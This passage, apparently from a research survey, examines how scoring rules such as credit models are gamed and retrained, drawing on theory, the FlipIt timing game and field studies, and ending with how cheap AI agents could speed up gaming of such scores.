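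Drift also changes which retraining method works best. Gradient steps that shrink over time help a scorer converge to a fixed target, but they leave it further and further behind a moving one. If the step in round t covers 1/t of the distance to a target that moves by Δ per round, the gap grows by about Δ/2 per round. Lee and Zrnic's guarantee for greedy deployment with shrinking steps ensures that average excess loss approaches zero only if the target's movements shrink faster than 1/t, though they don't know whether a better guarantee is possible. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) had already analysed how closely gradient methods can track a moving target, including one that responds to the rule.

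A scorer that tries to anticipate people's responses has an even weaker guarantee. Lee and Zrnic studied the trial deployments described earlier, in which the scorer tries two slightly different rules each round. For convex losses, the scorer's total regret relative to the moving optimum after k rounds is at most proportional to √k × (1 + the distance the optimum has travelled). If the optimum moves steadily, this bound grows as k to the power 1.5, faster than the number of rounds, so it gives no guarantee about the average loss.

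### When the drift is aimed at the rule

Lee and Zrnic assume that the deployed rule doesn't affect the outside data. That is reasonable for seasons and recessions, but people look for exploits because of the rule. They search where it gives the largest rewards, and they search again when an update blocks the exploit they were using.

The lag inequality would still hold after this change, because it applies to any sequence of outside data. But "stable point" would mean less, because it is the rule that would fit best if the exploits in use stayed the same. If the scorer deployed that rule, people would start looking for ways around it.

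The speed of the drift would also depend on how often the scorer updates. Suppose exploits appear at a steady rate, moving the stable point by 0.03 per month. A lender with ρ = 0.5 that refits twice a month instead of once cuts the bound from 0.06 to 0.03. Now suppose that the current exploit works until an update stops it, and that each update prompts a search that moves the stable point by 0.03. The bound is then 0.06 whether the lender refits monthly or daily, because refitting more often also brings on the next exploit sooner. In reality, finding an exploit takes time, so very fast updates should still help somewhat. No theorem discussed so far covers this case, and the scorer would have to measure how much v rises when T falls.

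Deliberate exploiters could also time their exploits to increase the lender's error. With b = 0.5, steady drift of 0.03 per round left the lender 0.02 from the stable weight. People could instead drop an exploit just before the lender cuts the weight, and bring it back just before the lender raises it. The stable weight would still move by 0.03 per round, but back and forth, always away from where the next refit will land. The error would then reach the full 0.06, three times as much. This takes foresight and coordination, as does the leadership by scored parties in the previous section.

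### A game about timing

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models computer security as a game in which two players compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a server, and choose when to act. A player takes control by making a move, which carries a penalty, and keeps it until the other player moves. Neither can see who is in control without making a move. For example, an attacker who steals a password controls the account until the owner resets it, and the owner can't tell beforehand whether a reset is needed.

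In the simplest version, each side moves at regular intervals, starting at a random time. Consider the period between two consecutive moves by the faster side. If the slower side moves during that period, it does so on average halfway through, and holds control for the remaining half. The chance that it moves at all during the period is the slower rate divided by the faster rate. The shares of time in control are therefore

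slower side: slower rate / (2 × faster rate)

faster side: 1 − slower rate / (2 × faster rate)

| How many times faster | Faster side's share | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 2.5% |

Suppose gamers find a working exploit every day, and every ten days the scorer blocks all the exploits found so far. The score is then sound for half a day on average after each update, or 5% of the time. If gamers found an exploit every ten days and the scorer updated daily, the score would be sound 95% of the time. Updating twice a day would add only another 2.5 percentage points.

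The side that needs fewer resources to move can move more often. Suppose each move takes resources worth one day of control for the scorer and ten days for the gamers. In the Nash equilibrium that van Dijk and colleagues calculated, the scorer moves every 20 days and the gamers every 200 days. The gamers then hold control 5% of the time, which is worth exactly as much as the resources they use, so they have no net gain. If the scorer moves more often, the gamers do best to give up. Van Dijk and colleagues mainly advise reducing the resources one's own moves require, so that one can move often enough to discourage the other side.

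A regular schedule is dangerous if the other side can work it out. An attacker who learns when the defender last moved can strike immediately after each move and hold control almost all the time, even if both sides move equally often. A lender that refits on the first of every month would face this problem if gamers saved their new exploits for the second. In the example, the scorer would have to move more often than every 10 days to drive such gamers out, compared with every 20 days before. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest choosing the intervals at random from an exponential distribution, so that the time since the last move doesn't help predict the next one. In their simulations, adding a fixed wait before each random interval raised the defender's net benefit by a further 15% to 140%.

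FlipIt describes a contest over exploits more directly than the lag formula does, because each side chooses how fast to move against the other. But control in FlipIt is all or nothing, whereas a scoring rule can be slightly wrong. More importantly, a move in FlipIt always works immediately. Resetting a password locks out a thief even if the owner doesn't know how the theft happened, but retraining blocks an exploit only if the training data already show who used it and what their outcomes were. The time needed to collect that data therefore limits how often a scorer can usefully update.

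### How much data each update needs

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the scorer sees the whole population, but they also proved a version for limited samples. The scorer collects fresh cases after each deployment and fits the next rule to those cases alone. To get within a distance δ of the stable point, the number of cases it needs in round t is proportional to

(1/(εδ))ᵐ × log(t/p)

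Here m is the number of values the scorer records about each case, including the outcome, and p is the accepted chance of failure. The theorem also requires ρ below ½ instead of 1, because sampling error can add as much to the distance as the response does.

Because of the exponent m, halving δ multiplies this number by 8 if there are three numbers per case, and by 2,048 if there are eleven, as in the credit simulator with its ten features and one outcome. This is much more than retraining normally needs, because the proof requires each sample to resemble the population in every respect, which is hard with many features, while a lender only has to estimate its weights well. The results for gradient steps on single cases, described earlier, have no such exponent.

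Even without that exponent, a scorer can update too often. If it refits every T days on the cases from those days alone, a shorter interval means less drift but also a smaller sample. Suppose a lender receives 100 usable cases a day and the sampling error in its weight is 2.5 divided by the square root of the number of cases. We add this error to Δ in the lag formula, as if it always pointed the wrong way. The table uses ρ = 0.5.

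| Drift per day | Days between updates | Drift per update | Sampling error | Bound on the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 0.008 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.008 | 6.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

At the slower drift, updating every 25 days is best, and updating daily is worse than updating every 100 days. When the drift is eight times as fast, the best interval falls to about six days, but the bound still doubles. Each time the drift rate doubles, the bound rises by 26%, even if the lender always picks the best interval. To hold the lag constant, the lender would need to receive more cases per day as well as update more often.

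### Waiting for outcomes

Many outcomes take a long time to appear. In the American credit data from an earlier section, finding out who has defaulted takes about two years. A lender that waits for complete outcomes can refit its rule every day, but the newest loans in its training data will still be about two years old.

If outcomes arrive after h days, each new rule fits the data of h days earlier, and the stable point has had that much longer to move. Repeating the earlier derivation gives a bound of

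v(T + h)/(1 − ρ)

With h = 730 days, going from monthly to daily updates reduces T + h from 760 days to 731, which lowers the bound by less than 4%. The lender would gain far more by finding an earlier sign of trouble, such as a missed payment in the first few months. But an early sign is only a stand-in for the final outcome, and borrowers who learn that the lender uses it can pay on time only during those months.

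### Outcomes the scorer never sees

A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, showed that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a rule as wrong as the permitted range allows, even if nobody changes their behavior in response.

In one example, every applicant would repay a loan, and the lender uses a single feature, which is 1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the rest. The lender predicts repayment by logistic regression with one weight between 0 and some maximum, and accepts applicants whose feature times the weight is at least zero. With complete data, the best weight is 0, because a positive weight would underestimate how likely the 90% whose feature is −1 are to repay. But a lender that starts with a positive weight accepts only the other 10%. They all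 repay, so the lender raises the weight to the maximum. That weight fits its records better than any other allowed weight, even though the lender is rejecting 90% of good borrowers.

Exploits make this problem worse. A lender that notices a new exploit may start rejecting every applicant whose record suggests they used it. It then gets no repayment data on these applicants, so it can't tell when the exploit has fallen out of use and most people with that record are honest again.

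Valdrighi and colleagues propose using the features of rejected applicants together with upper and lower limits on their chance of repayment. The lender chooses the rule that does best under a pessimistic assumption about where between those limits the truth lies. If each refit then lands within a distance κ of where complete data would have put it (this κ is unrelated to Hardt's feedback coefficient), the rule ends up within

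κ/(1 − ρ)

of the stable point. This has the same form as the lag formula because both describe an error that comes back in every round. With missing outcomes and drift together, the bound is (κ + Δ)/(1 − ρ).

The limits come from similar applicants the lender accepted in the past, and from an assumption about how quickly the chance of repayment can change as the features change. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds, this method ended closer to the stable rule than the alternatives, and its loss was close to that of a lender with complete data. It also worked well when the assumed rate of change was off by up to 50%. Simply reusing data from earlier rounds gave almost the same results as ordinary training on accepted cases.

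In the simulation, an applicant with a given credit score always had the same chance of repaying. But when a new exploit spreads, that chance falls, and limits based on borrowers from previous years can be wrong. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a lender can't learn the assumed rate of change from accepted applicants alone. In another experiment, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random. A real lender could do the same and would also get fresh evidence on old exploits, but it would have to lend to some applicants who fail its own rule.

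### Telling one kind of drift from another

When a scorer's data change, the right response depends on the cause. If the economy is shifting, updating more often reduces the lag. If applicants are reacting strongly to the last update, another full refit may add to the swings, and smaller updates or a penalty on large weights would work better. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that standard remedies for drift, such as continually updating the model on new data, may not work when the model itself causes the drift.

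Ordinary drift detectors compare recent data with older data and raise an alarm if they differ. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that such an alarm shows at most that the chosen stretches of data look different, and that there is often no practical way to check whether the underlying process has changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives more reason for optimism, because different causes of drift produced different patterns in its simulated data. A change in the outcome alone, for example, made predictions less accurate without altering the distribution of the features. But two causes can also produce the same pattern. Either gaming or a bank's marketing campaign could raise the number of credit lines without raising repayment.

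An experiment can separate drift caused by predictions from drift with outside causes. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) divide a feature into bands and temporarily replace the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, positive in one band and negative in the next. They swap the pattern after a set number of cases, called a trial. If predictions influence the data, the mix of cases will shift during each trial depending on the predictions each band received. A statistical test then compares the shifts for correct and incorrect predictions. Outside drift isn't expected to follow the pattern, so it should mostly cancel out.

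In simulations of 100,000 cases, this method detected all but the weakest feedback when the trials were long enough. It raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, which Gower-Winter and colleagues consider low, although they had set the test's threshold at 1%. A common detector that monitors the features also detected most of the feedback, but it can't distinguish feedback from other drift. Another detector, which monitors the error rate, missed the feedback every time because self-fulfilling feedback doesn't have to make predictions worse.

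The method requires the scorer to make some decisions that it knows to be arbitrary. A lender, for example, would turn down some good applicants and accept some bad ones to learn about its own influence. The method also failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, and it became unreliable when outside changes came more often than the trials. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known feedback to test it on, so they added simulated feedback to existing ones. A scorer also has to run the test early, because once retraining has settled, the data stop changing and there is no drift to detect.

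Such a test would probably miss new exploits even under good conditions. It is designed to detect quick responses to predictions that change from one trial to the next. People may need months to find an exploit in the real rule, and they have no reason to look for one in an arbitrary pattern that will soon disappear. A scorer could therefore run the experiment, find little feedback, and attribute the remaining drift to outside causes. The scorer might then update more often, even though each update makes people search for exploits faster.

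## How do people respond to scoring rules in practice?

The theorems hold for any given difficulty of gaming, speed of adaptation and strength of feedback, but a scorer has to measure these in its own population. A few field studies have measured some of them. People responded in every case, sometimes smoothly and sometimes by moving exactly to a cutoff.

### Measuring the cost of gaming

The most direct measurement comes from Kenya, where many lenders use data about applicants' phone use to decide on small loans. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025) built an app that collected similar data from 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and paid them according to what it recorded. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, but the average weekly payment was close to the size of a typical digital loan at the time, about $5.

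In the first part of the study, each participant received a random offer every week. Most offers paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A few deducted money for a behaviour, and in control weeks people received the same amount whatever they did. Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing a behaviour from x to x′ costs c(x′ − x)²/2. This is the quadratic cost from the first section, with ε = 1/c, so a reward of θ cents per action should change the behaviour by θ/c.

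| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions per week for a reward of 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texting, the easiest behaviour in the table, responds more than a hundred times as strongly as the hardest. Sensitivity depends on the largest shift, so texting would determine ε for a rule that uses all five behaviours. But the individual estimates are rough. A simpler comparison put the effect of a one-cent reward at 24.5 extra texts sent, with a standard error of 16.

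In the August 2026 appendix to their paper, Björkegren and colleagues pooled the behaviours and also found that people changed them roughly in proportion to the reward, as a model with quadratic costs predicts. People reacted less to deductions, though few participants faced them. Payments rose gradually with each action, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do to get past a cutoff.

The assumption that everyone finds it equally hard to change their behaviour clearly failed. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as people at the 10th percentile. Those who described their technical skills as advanced had an average advantage of only 9%, so the scorer could not have predicted most of the difference from that answer. Easy behaviours also varied more between people than hard ones did. A rule that relies on texts therefore has to account for a large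 shift in behaviour that differs greatly between people.

### What people know about the rule

In the second part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants knew only which trait the app was predicting. Others saw the formula and had a calculator for trying out different amounts of each behaviour.

People who didn't see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Across all the rules, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% among people who saw the formula. Most of these changes were individually too small to distinguish from chance, but the difference between the groups suggests that full knowledge of the rule, which the standard model assumes, matters a great deal.

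Knowing how an algorithm works doesn't always help people respond well to it. In an experiment in *Strategic Information Disclosure to Classification Algorithms* (Hagenbach and Salas, 2025), participants chose what to reveal about themselves to try to stop an algorithm from guessing a particular characteristic. Information about the algorithm helped them notice correlations they would have missed, but it also made them overthink and choose the best strategy less often.

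Task difficulty may explain why the two experiments differ. The Kenyan participants saw a price for each action, while those in the other experiment had to judge whether their combination of characteristics was common. A lender that publishes a simple points system should therefore expect more accurate gaming than one that publishes a complicated model.

### Testing a rule that anticipates gaming

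Björkegren and colleagues compared two kinds of rule. They fitted the ordinary kind with LASSO, a standard regression method that keeps only the most useful features, and assumed that people would behave as they did in control weeks. For the robust kind, they used the estimated costs to predict how people would respond, then chose the weights with the lowest error after that response. If the cost estimates were right, the robust kind would be the performative optimum among rules with at most three features, apart from a small penalty on large weights.

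For income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the robust rule deducted 0.107 cents. Based on the cost estimates, people would be expected to send 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule and 3 fewer under the robust rule. Outgoing calls are harder to change, and the robust rule lowered their weight by only 13%.

The next table covers all the outcomes the app guessed, including income, performance on an intelligence test and marital status. The error is the root mean squared error, which is the typical gap, in dollars, between what people received under a rule and what they should have received.

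| Situation | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule in use, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule in use, formula published | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Model's prediction for a published formula | 7.78 | 4.02 |

Publishing the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The published robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the secret ordinary rule's. The robust rule's advantage over the ordinary rule when both were published was statistically significant for all outcomes together (p = 0.021), but not for income alone.

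The experiment probably overstates the benefit for a typical scorer. Björkegren and colleagues chose outcomes partly because the two methods gave clearly different rules for them, and they acknowledge that these outcomes may not be representative. Some of the rules also had little accuracy to lose, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and a similar share of the variation in intelligence test scores.

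The bottom row of the table shows that the model greatly overestimated the damage from gaming the ordinary rule. It predicted that the error would rise by about $4.12 when people responded to the formula, but publishing the formula raised it by only $0.86. The robust rule still did better because the model identified which weights were risky, even though it overestimated the risk. For the robust rule, the prediction was off by only $0.11. Lin and Zrnic's guarantee would be very loose here because it depends on the model's largest error. A model can still lead a scorer to a good rule when its large errors are about rules the scorer would avoid anyway.

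Much of the improvement came from accounting for people's unequal ability to game the rules. When Björkegren and colleagues left unobserved differences between people out of their model, it predicted the performance of published rules no better than a model that assumed nobody would respond. A scorer who knows only how hard gaming is on average may therefore gain little from anticipating it.

A rough estimate of the costs may be enough in some cases, though. The researchers also asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the offers. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. In a simulation for income, a rule based on the survey still achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the experimental costs gave, but for the intelligence test it achieved none.

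### Bunching at a cutoff

The response to a poverty score in Colombia was much more abrupt. In the 1990s, the government began giving families a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on interviews about their housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that when local officials received the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at 47, with more families than expected on the eligible side.

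The records cover about 18 million people in towns and cities, from interviews between 1994 and 2003. There were stories of families hiding their assets or borrowing children, but Camacho and Conover concentrate on local politicians and officials, who ran the interviews and processed the answers. They looked for municipalities where many families had almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% had scores below 47, and 91% had their interviews after 1997, when the formula became well known to officials. Most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so whoever manipulated the scores had usually changed the answers and let the computer calculate a lower score.

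The break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close. There was also some evidence that it was smaller where more community organisations and newspaper readers could monitor politicians. Both patterns fit a best response, in which people weigh the gain from gaming against its drawbacks. But the standard model assumes that people choose their own features, whereas here politicians stood to gain votes from changes to families' features.

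Other surveys help rule out a real change in living conditions as the cause of the bunching. National household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003 asked similar questions but didn't affect anyone's benefits, and scores calculated from them had no break at the cutoff. Researchers could therefore identify the bunching as gaming without relying on the scorer's own records. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

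The abruptness also helps explain when the theory's perfect gamers might exist. Like the New York teachers, the Colombian officials knew the rule and controlled the record. Ordinary loan applicants seldom have both advantages. Retraining a cutoff is therefore more likely to cause the instability described earlier if the data come from intermediaries who benefit from the result.

Before officials had the formula, many people wrongly thought that an interview was enough to qualify, so some politicians arranged more interviews around elections.

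### When the same record comes to mean something else

Fybish and Susnjak (2025) review 84 works in *When Predictions Shape Reality* and note that strategic classification usually assumes that people respond rationally and that their responses don't change the outcome. The American mortgage market before the financial crisis shows that a record's meaning can change even if the record doesn't.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitised subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006. These were loans to borrowers with weak credit that were packaged and sold to investors. The investors saw reported facts such as a borrower's credit score, but not everything a loan officer might learn in an interview. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to collect or use the unreported information. They could profit from a loan if the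 reported facts looked good, even if they had reason to doubt the borrower.

Suppose two applicants both have a credit score of 640, and one is about to lose her job. A lender that keeps its loans has a reason to find this out and reject her, but one that sells them can accept both. When lenders start selling their loans, borrowers with a score of 640 therefore become riskier on average, even though nobody's score has changed. A default model fitted to earlier loans will then predict too few defaults. Rajan and colleagues found this pattern, especially among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

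The study is evidence of how much gaming damages the signal. Its findings contradict both the assumption that outcomes don't change and Hardt's weaker assumption that the signal is stable. It doesn't give a clean estimate of the feedback coefficient κ or the cost of gaming, because the housing market was changing at the same time. Rising house prices also made lenders less concerned about early defaults. The damage seems to have grown gradually as securitisation spread, but a market-wide trend isn't enough to tell whether individual lenders changed their practices smoothly or all at once.

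### Feedback without gaming

Researchers can measure feedback much more directly on search engines, because search engines can show different rankings for the same search. In *An Engine Not a Camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used a browser extension that randomly rearranged volunteers' search results. By comparing tens of thousands of clicks, they could separate the effect of a result's position from that of its content. They were measuring performative power, which Fybish and Susnjak describe as the impact that a firm can have on people's behaviour.

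This quantity is related to κ but isn't the same. The experiment measures how position changes clicks, while κ measures how a prediction changes the outcome. To estimate κ, a scorer would also need to know how its predictions determine positions. A tiny change in one page's score can swap two pages with nearly equal scores, which makes the number of clicks jump, but the same change has no effect when the scores are far apart. Averaging over many searches would smooth out some of these jumps.

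Users who click on the top result aren't trying to influence the ranking, so they don't need to know the ranking rule or spend effort or money gaming it. Website owners do game rankings, but an experiment that only rearranges results on users' screens doesn't capture their responses.

### How long responses take

The time people need to respond to a scoring rule depends heavily on how they learn about it. The Kenyan study also recounts a news report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a phone-based lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

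| Setting | Time in which the response appeared | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on rearranged search results | The same search | Users saw the new order immediately |
| Phone use under a published rule | About six days | Each rule lasted only one week |
| Fraud against a secret loan rule | Several months, then one day | The fraudster had to discover the rule first |
| Poverty scores in Colombia | Somewhere between mid-1997 and 2003 | Officials had to get the formula, and most households had only one interview |
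| Subprime mortgages | Years, within 1997–2006 | Securitisation spread gradually |

None of these cases provides a reliable value for λ, the share of the remaining adjustment that people make per step. Estimating it would require measuring the response several times after a single rule change. In Kenya, each offer ended after a week, so the experiment measured only the first week of the response. If people had completed a quarter of their eventual adjustment by then, the long-run sensitivity would be four times the estimate. It could also be lower if people lost interest after the first week. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover can date the release of the formula only to after July 1997, so it is hard to say exactly how quickly officials began to use it.

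The fraudster's case also doesn't fit a constant λ. The lender would have seen little change for months and then a large loss in one day. It could not have foreseen the loss by retraining on the previous month's data, because the damaging behaviour had not yet begun.

### Several rounds of updating

None of these studies follows a scorer and the people it scores through several rounds of retraining and response. The Kenyan participants faced new rules every week, but the researchers assigned the rules at random or fitted them to earlier control data, rather than refitting them to the behaviour that the previous rule had caused.

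Björkegren and colleagues simulated such retraining with the costs they had measured. For both income and the intelligence test, the error came close to that of the robust rule after about four rounds and then began to rise. The rise was small for income, but for the intelligence test the retrained rule eventually did worse than the original rule had without retraining. In a separate simulation with invented costs, retraining alternated between two very different sets of weights, and using all the data collected so far reduced the swings. The measured costs are more realistic than those in the credit simulation from the earlier sections, but the results of both simulations here still depend on the assumption that people follow the best-response formula in every round.

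Colombia came closer to a real second round when it replaced its first census of the poor with a second. Camacho and Conover cite research that found manipulation by individuals in the second census too. Replacing the census evidently didn't end the gaming, but two rounds, years apart, are too few to show whether the process was settling.

More recent work with real data has mostly addressed other questions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model fitted to a sample will work for a whole population when people respond to its predictions. They illustrate their results with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. In this setting, people predicted to be at high risk of long-term unemployment can receive job training that makes the prediction wrong, so outcomes change even though nobody is gaming the score.

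The evidence that retraining converges still comes mostly from simulations. The Kenyan design could test this directly if each week's rule were fitted to the behaviour recorded under the previous week's rule. A comparison group whose rule stayed the same would show how much of the change came from retraining and how much from people still learning the first rule.

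## What changes when the scored parties are fast AI agents?

The people in the field studies took from a few days to several years to respond to a score. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser, could do much of that work faster and for less money. Agents change quantities that are already in the theory's models: the cost of gaming, how many adaptation steps fit between two updates, how alike the responses are, and how smoothly those responses vary with the rule.

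By general measures, AI models are quickly becoming more capable and cheaper. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per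 year.

Neither trend measures gaming, but these models do well on tasks with checkable results, and raising a score is one of those tasks.

### Cheaper gaming

With quadratic costs, a scored party moves a feature by ε times the feature's weight, and 1/ε measures how costly the move is. AI reduces only the part of this cost that comes from work a model can do, so fees, identity checks and waiting periods remain. In the table, 1/ε starts at 10, and the price of the work then falls 13-fold, as it would in a year at Roodman's rate.

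| Share of the cost that is work AI can do | ε at the start | ε a year later | Highest ε that AI can bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 1.3 | no limit |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.2 |

If the loss has β equal to γ, the contraction factor ρ equals ε. Retraining then loses its convergence guarantee within a year in the first row, gradually approaches the threshold in the second, and stays far below it in the third. The numbers are invented, but they show why a 13-fold fall in the price of AI doesn't mean a 13-fold rise in sensitivity. A scorer has to estimate how much of the difficulty of gaming each feature comes from work that AI can do. For a cover letter, almost all of it does. In the Kenyan study, software could send any number of texts, but getting texts from more people would still take accomplices or extra SIM cards.

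### AI-written job applications

The best field evidence also comes from cover letters. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) is a study of Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18 for how well the proposal fitted the job.

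| Measure | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from opening the job post to applying | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average proposal score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut with the same effect as a one-standard-deviation better reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |

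The later figures cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024, except for applications per job, which cover the whole period after ChatGPT's release. Proposal scores had also become more spread out, so the value of each point fell more steeply than the table suggests, from about $9 to about $3.

Employers had good reason to discount the proposals. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the score was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, the estimated difference was almost exactly zero. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer even had lower scores, because workers who clicked the button and submitted the result immediately got a well-tailored text.

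In the credit-line example, gaming weakened a connection that existed for other reasons, but here tailored proposals indicated ability only because writing them took effort. Galdin and Silbert use a model in which more capable workers find it easier to tailor a proposal, so they do it more often, and employers learn to treat tailoring as a sign of ability. If writing takes no effort, employers can no longer use proposals to identify more capable workers. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market without proposals, using only data from before ChatGPT, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These are the model's predictions, and the data do not show how often employers actually hired workers of each ability level after 2022.

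Their before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other changes on the site. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, come closer to isolating the effect of AI. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced its writing tool without warning, and only workers on certain membership plans could use it. Cui and colleagues compared workers with and without access, using 5 million letters for over 100,000 jobs. They measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between the letter and the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations and the chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, from a base of about 7%. The callback estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect faded after two months.

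That decline is rare evidence of how scorers respond to gaming. Employers could not see who used the tool, which produced 17% of all letters. Even so, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% after its launch, while the correlation between callbacks and workers' past reviews rose by 5%. Thousands of employers, deciding separately, had in effect put less weight on the feature that had become easy to game. Cui and colleagues point out that relying more on reviews may favour established workers over newcomers.

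AI doesn't always have this effect. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't bring more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. In a discussion of his paper *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can make skill easier to see if skilled people benefit more from it. On Freelancer.com, however, the best writers gained 27% less in tailoring than the weakest.

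### More attempts between updates

A faster agent can make more attempts before the scorer next updates, which raises n, the number of adaptation steps per update interval. This is mostly an inference. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, applications per worker rose only from 10.4 to 12.8. Applications per job more than doubled, mainly because more workers were competing for fewer jobs.

If the inference is right, fast agents remove the damping that slow adaptation provides. In the earlier example with a lender and slow applicants, retraining settled if b, the strength of gaming, was below 2/λₙ − 1, where λₙ is the share of the response completed between updates. Suppose each attempt completes 1% of the remaining response. With 30 attempts per update, λₙ is 26%, and retraining settles for any b below 6.7. With 300 attempts, λₙ is 95% and the limit drops to 1.1. With 3,000 attempts, the limit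 is only slightly lower, because it can't fall below 1. Agents therefore make the most difference to scorers that update often and have relied, perhaps without knowing it, on people being slow. They make little difference to a lender that revises its rule every two years, because its applicants already finish adapting between revisions.

An agent can use its speed only if it gets feedback on its attempts, and a cap on submissions limits that feedback. Freelancer.com lets free members submit 6 applications a month and members on the cheapest plan with its AI proposal tool submit 100, no matter how many proposals the tool could write. A cap works less well if the agent can build its own copy of the scoring rule from past decisions. The agent can then run thousands of trials on the copy and submit only the best result, so the scorer never sees the trials.

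### Search by trial

Trial and error could also make responses more abrupt, though this too is an inference. Suppose the cutoff is 50, each attempt changes an applicant's score by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and the agent stops at the first attempt that passes.

| Score before gaming | Chance of passing with 1 attempt | With 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 25% | nearly 100% |
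| 45 | 4.8% | 99% |
| 42 | 0.4% | 32% |
| 40 | 0.04% | 4% |

With 100 attempts, nearly everyone at 45 or above gets in and hardly anyone at 40 does. Those at 45 who get in score about 1.2 points above the cutoff on average. The agent doesn't need to know the rule, yet its results look much like those of the perfect gamers in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model. A school that retrains on such data may therefore find no stable cutoff if other applicants never game.

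This is less of a concern with a graded score. The agent has no cutoff to stop at, so it keeps its best result. On average, the best of 100 attempts is 7.5 points above the starting score and the best of 1,000 is 9.7 points above it, so ten times as many attempts add only about two points. But if attempts take almost no effort, the agent will search just as hard when the feature has a small weight as when it has a large one. Lowering the weight then doesn't reduce the agent's response unless the weight reaches zero. This is close to the case of effortless faking, where no penalty on large weights could end the cycle.

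### Do copies of one model respond alike?

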